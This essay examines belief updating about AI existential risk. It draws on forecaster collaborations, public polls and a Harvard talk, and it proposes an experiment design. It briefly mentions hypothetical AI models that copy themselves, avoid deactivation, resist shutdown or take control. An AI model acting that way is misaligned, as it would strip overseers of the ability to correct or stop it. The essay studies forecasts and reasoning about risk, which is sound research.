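Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting one who only corrected a typo. The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points. In odds, the concerned group's median was about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

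Arguments explain little of even this change. Three of the six people who became less worried credited how politicians and the public had reacted to AI since GPT-4's release. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to AI taking control without a catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock either. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists were similar to the ones the other side had written for itself. For instance, both sides' lists of reasons for calm included the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence for theories of AI danger. However, Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves. A harder test would have been to ask neutral readers to guess which side had written each list.

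People in other fields also tend to keep their views after working with an opponent. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars were asked whether such a project had changed their own or their adversary's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the deadlock over AI needs no special explanation.

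### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events by 2030 that might change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and longer forecasts on four questions.

The question most likely to bring the two sides together was about dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar organisation will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the typical pair of opponents, to whom they gave the aliases Blake and Yael:

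| | p(doom) now | Chance of a yes | p(doom) if yes | p(doom) if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptical) | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap between them | 22.7 points | | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

Averaging their two forecasts of a yes, on the odds scale, gives 22.2%. The gap they should expect in 2030 is therefore:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

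Twenty-two people spent eight weeks looking for questions, and the answer to one of the best they found would close, on average, about 5% of the gap between Blake and Yael. A yes would push the two further apart, because it would frighten Yael much more than Blake. They converge on average only because a no is more likely and would reassure Yael.

Under the rules for honest updating, small expected changes like Blake's aren't a sign of stubbornness. The median sceptic put the chance of a yes at only 1%, but said a yes would raise her p(doom) tenfold, to 1%.

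Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the best one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would change their estimate to 1% if the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI reached 5%. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6% if at least three out of five named safety researchers halved theirs, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change in that case.

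Loyalty to a side and sensible deference would both produce this pattern. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds, they have probably seen something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think deference is more likely but don't claim to have distinguished between the two. A sceptic who already thinks the safety researchers are far too worried also learns little when those researchers become less worried.

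### Disagreement about the next thousand years

The two groups were much closer on the distant future. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and concerned participants gave 88%. The organisers also asked about a set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that at least one would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

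The two groups disagreed about when AI will have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had often driven other species to extinction.

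Someone who couldn't bear to think about an AI catastrophe would be unlikely to give it a 30% chance over any period. One of the 11 sceptics commented on Astral Codex Ten that the group broadly agreed that even a risk of 0.1% to 1% was "frighteningly high". But a disaster in 2450 threatens nobody alive today, so a frightened person could admit the danger and still take comfort in expecting it later. Likewise, someone who wants their work to be very important has a reason to expect the danger within their own career. The dates are consistent with both motives, but also with honest disagreement about how fast the world changes.

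The definition of catastrophe accounts for only part of the disagreement. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median estimate was 1%, about ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe, while the other group's was 32%.

Personality may also contribute to the disagreement. In their project summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024) note that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met their deadlines more often, and that some early readers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experience. With 22 people this is speculation, but a difference in temperament could keep two groups in disagreement even if neither wanted its conclusion to be true.

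### Choosing people who had already resisted

The organisers chose the sceptics partly because their estimates were low, and the sceptics had already heard attempts to persuade them during one tournament, so a sudden change of mind would have been surprising. Still, in 80 hours they could plausibly have found a flaw in their earlier thinking and raised their estimates by several points. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were not chosen for scepticism, also hardly changed their estimates.

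The way the doubters were selected affects how much an observer should learn from their response. Suppose Carol, the observer, wants to know whether the arguments for AI risk are strong. After such long exposure, a group of ordinary open-minded doubters would have a 60% chance of raising their estimates to several per cent if the arguments were strong, and a 5% chance if they were weak. If their estimates don't rise that far, the likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, so Carol should cut her odds that the arguments are strong by more than half. If the organisers instead picked unusually firm doubters, the chance of such a rise might be only 20% if the arguments were strong and still 5% if they were weak. The ratio would then be 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, and her odds should fall by only about a sixth.

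The organisers chose concerned participants who could present their view well, so the fact that their estimates didn't drop to 1% is likewise only weak evidence against the sceptics' arguments.

Alexander had lowered his own estimate after the tournament, and he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he wouldn't keep lowering it with every new study. A motivated reasoner might say this to avoid reducing his p(doom) further. It is also a reasonable position, because the sceptics in the second study came from the tournament, so he could have predicted most of the second study's result from the tournament's.

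### Short arguments shown to the public

Most people haven't spent years on the subject, so an argument is more likely to be new to them. The research group AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in its main round, and described the procedure in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, would ever cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was, and gave the estimate again.

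Ten of the texts were real arguments, which AI Impacts also published separately in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One of them is that people will build highly competent AI systems with goals of their own, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and end up in a world that the AIs control. The eleventh text, a control, had the same introduction announcing an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

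In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The real arguments raised p(doom) by about 1.3 percentage points on average, from a starting mean of 24%. If 500 people answered, about 100 raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. Chance would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time if both directions were equally likely.

The text about music raised estimates less than most of the real arguments did, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts. Readers' ratings are therefore a poor guide to an argument's quality. One participant rated a text 4 out of 5 and then cut his p(doom) from 26% to zero.

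In an earlier round of the poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. People may have found the counterarguments better than the arguments, or may have followed whatever they read last. Estimates changed more often when people used a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

The least effective text reported that experts put a substantial probability, such as 5%, on human extinction. A commenter suggested that readers who started with higher estimates were lowering them towards 5%. If so, they were responding sensibly, even though the text was meant to alarm them.

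AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking. It doesn't report whether it assigned the texts at random or asked respondents again later. The result is more useful as a warning about how noisy such estimates are than as a ranking of arguments.

### A talk at Harvard

A live event had a larger effect. In March 2026, MIRI's Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. The question covered extinction and similarly severe disempowerment, with no date specified, and respondents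 were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 went up. The change depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
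| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who weigh evidence honestly would produce this pattern, because an argument gives them new information only the first time they hear it, but so would people who believe whatever an eloquent speaker tells them until they have heard a few others. The fall among experts comes from two people.

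People also became more confident, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain the most confidence. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but someone swayed by a good performance would also become more confident.

The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much estimates would have risen after an hour on another topic, or after an equally polished talk by a sceptic. People may have felt some pressure to give the speaker's answer, even anonymously. They were not surveyed again later to see whether the change lasted. Soares also co-wrote the paper about the effect of his own talk. The audience was unusual too, with a median estimate of about 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023.

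The Harvard audience's answers cast some doubt on the idea that people are calm about AI only because they haven't heard the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. That could mean exposure creates worry, or that worried people seek out the research. At Harvard, people who knew the arguments well arrived no more worried than those who didn't. The 2023 sceptics spent 80 hours on the arguments, and their estimates stayed near 0.1%. Both groups were highly selected, but their answers fit the second explanation better.

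### Responsive or gullible

How much people change their estimates after reading an argument can't distinguish good reasoning from bad unless we also know how much the evidence should have changed them. A gullible person changes his estimate after every argument, even an irrelevant one about music production. A well-informed person may not change hers at all, because she took the argument into account years ago.

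Political psychologists have faced the same problem. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, Bowes and colleagues (2025) ran two studies of how ideology relates to rigid belief, with 6,181 Americans. They defined rigidity as less evidence-based updating, so keeping a belief counts as rigid only when the evidence should have changed it.

For AI risk, an experimenter could show people strong and weak arguments on both sides. Let the shift be the number of times a text doubles a reader's odds of catastrophe, so that −1 means it halves them. A simple model is:

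shift = d × (g + r × Q) + m

Here d is +1 for an argument that the risk is high and −1 for an argument that it is low, and Q is 1 for a strong argument and 0 for a weak one. Responsiveness, r, is the extra effect of a strong argument. Gullibility, g, is how far any argument, even a weak one, moves the reader in its direction. The motive term, m, is positive for someone drawn to alarm and negative for someone drawn to reassurance.

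Here are four imaginary readers who each read one text of every kind:

| Reader | Strong, alarming | Weak, alarming | Strong, reassuring | Weak, reassuring | Average size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-driven (r = 1) | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | ½ |
| Drawn to alarm (g = ½, m = ½) | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Drawn to reassurance (g = ½, m = −½) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | ½ |
| Gullible (g = ½) | +½ | +½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |

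All four readers move by the same amount on average, so an experimenter can't use that figure alone to tell how open-minded each one is. The evidence-driven reader ignores both weak arguments, while the two motivated readers accept a weak argument as readily as a strong one if they like its conclusion. If all four start at 10% and the arguments' effects add together, the evidence-driven and gullible readers return to 10%, the reader drawn to alarm ends at 31%, and the reader drawn to reassurance ends at 2.7%.

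If the experimenter had used only the alarming texts, the evidence-driven and gullible readers would both have raised their estimates by half a doubling on average. For the same reason, it is hard to tell these two kinds of reader apart using a poll or talk that mainly argues for one side.

### An experiment with strong and weak arguments

The hardest part of this experiment would be deciding which arguments are strong, since raters who worry about AI will tend to prefer the alarming ones. The organisers could use equal numbers of concerned and sceptical raters and keep only the arguments whose strength both groups agreed on. They could also write two versions of each argument and put an error in one, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow or a statistic that measures something other than what is claimed, so that one version is weaker whatever the raters think of AI.

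The arguments should be new to the readers, or a well-informed person who has already considered them will look unresponsive. New findings from safety tests would work better than familiar theories, especially for specialists.

Some participants would read a placebo, such as AI Impacts' text about music. Half of them would see it under a heading that calls it a reason to fear AI, and half under a heading that calls it a reason not to. Any difference between the two groups' estimates must come from the heading. Other participants would answer twice without reading anything, which would show how much estimates change without a text.

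Before reading, participants would write down how different findings should change their estimates, as the forecasters did for the conditional trees. Suppose a woman whose estimate is 10% is about to read a report on whether AI models resist shutdown. She says she would raise her estimate to 20% if they do and lower it to 6% if they don't. By the martingale property, those answers are consistent with her current estimate only if she thinks there is about a 29% chance that the models resist.

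If she then reads that the models don't resist but keeps her estimate at 10%, she has broken her own rule. She may have a good reason, such as a flaw in the report that she couldn't have foreseen. But if sceptics and people drawn to alarm both find such flaws mainly in reports that go against their leanings, honest reading is a poor explanation for the pattern.

The organisers would also have to compare concerned and sceptical readers of the same texts. If the strong alarming arguments happened to be better than the strong reassuring ones, unbiased readers would raise their estimates of the risk and appear to be engaged in motivated reasoning. The imbalance would affect unbiased readers in both groups in the same way, so a difference between the groups would be more informative than the change in either.

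The test would need far more than 22 readers. If shifts in readers' estimates typically varied by one doubling in either direction, detecting a difference of a quarter of a doubling between a strong argument and a weak one would take about 250 readers per text. The organisers should then ask everyone again a month later, when the pressure to please has faded and people have had time to remember their objections.
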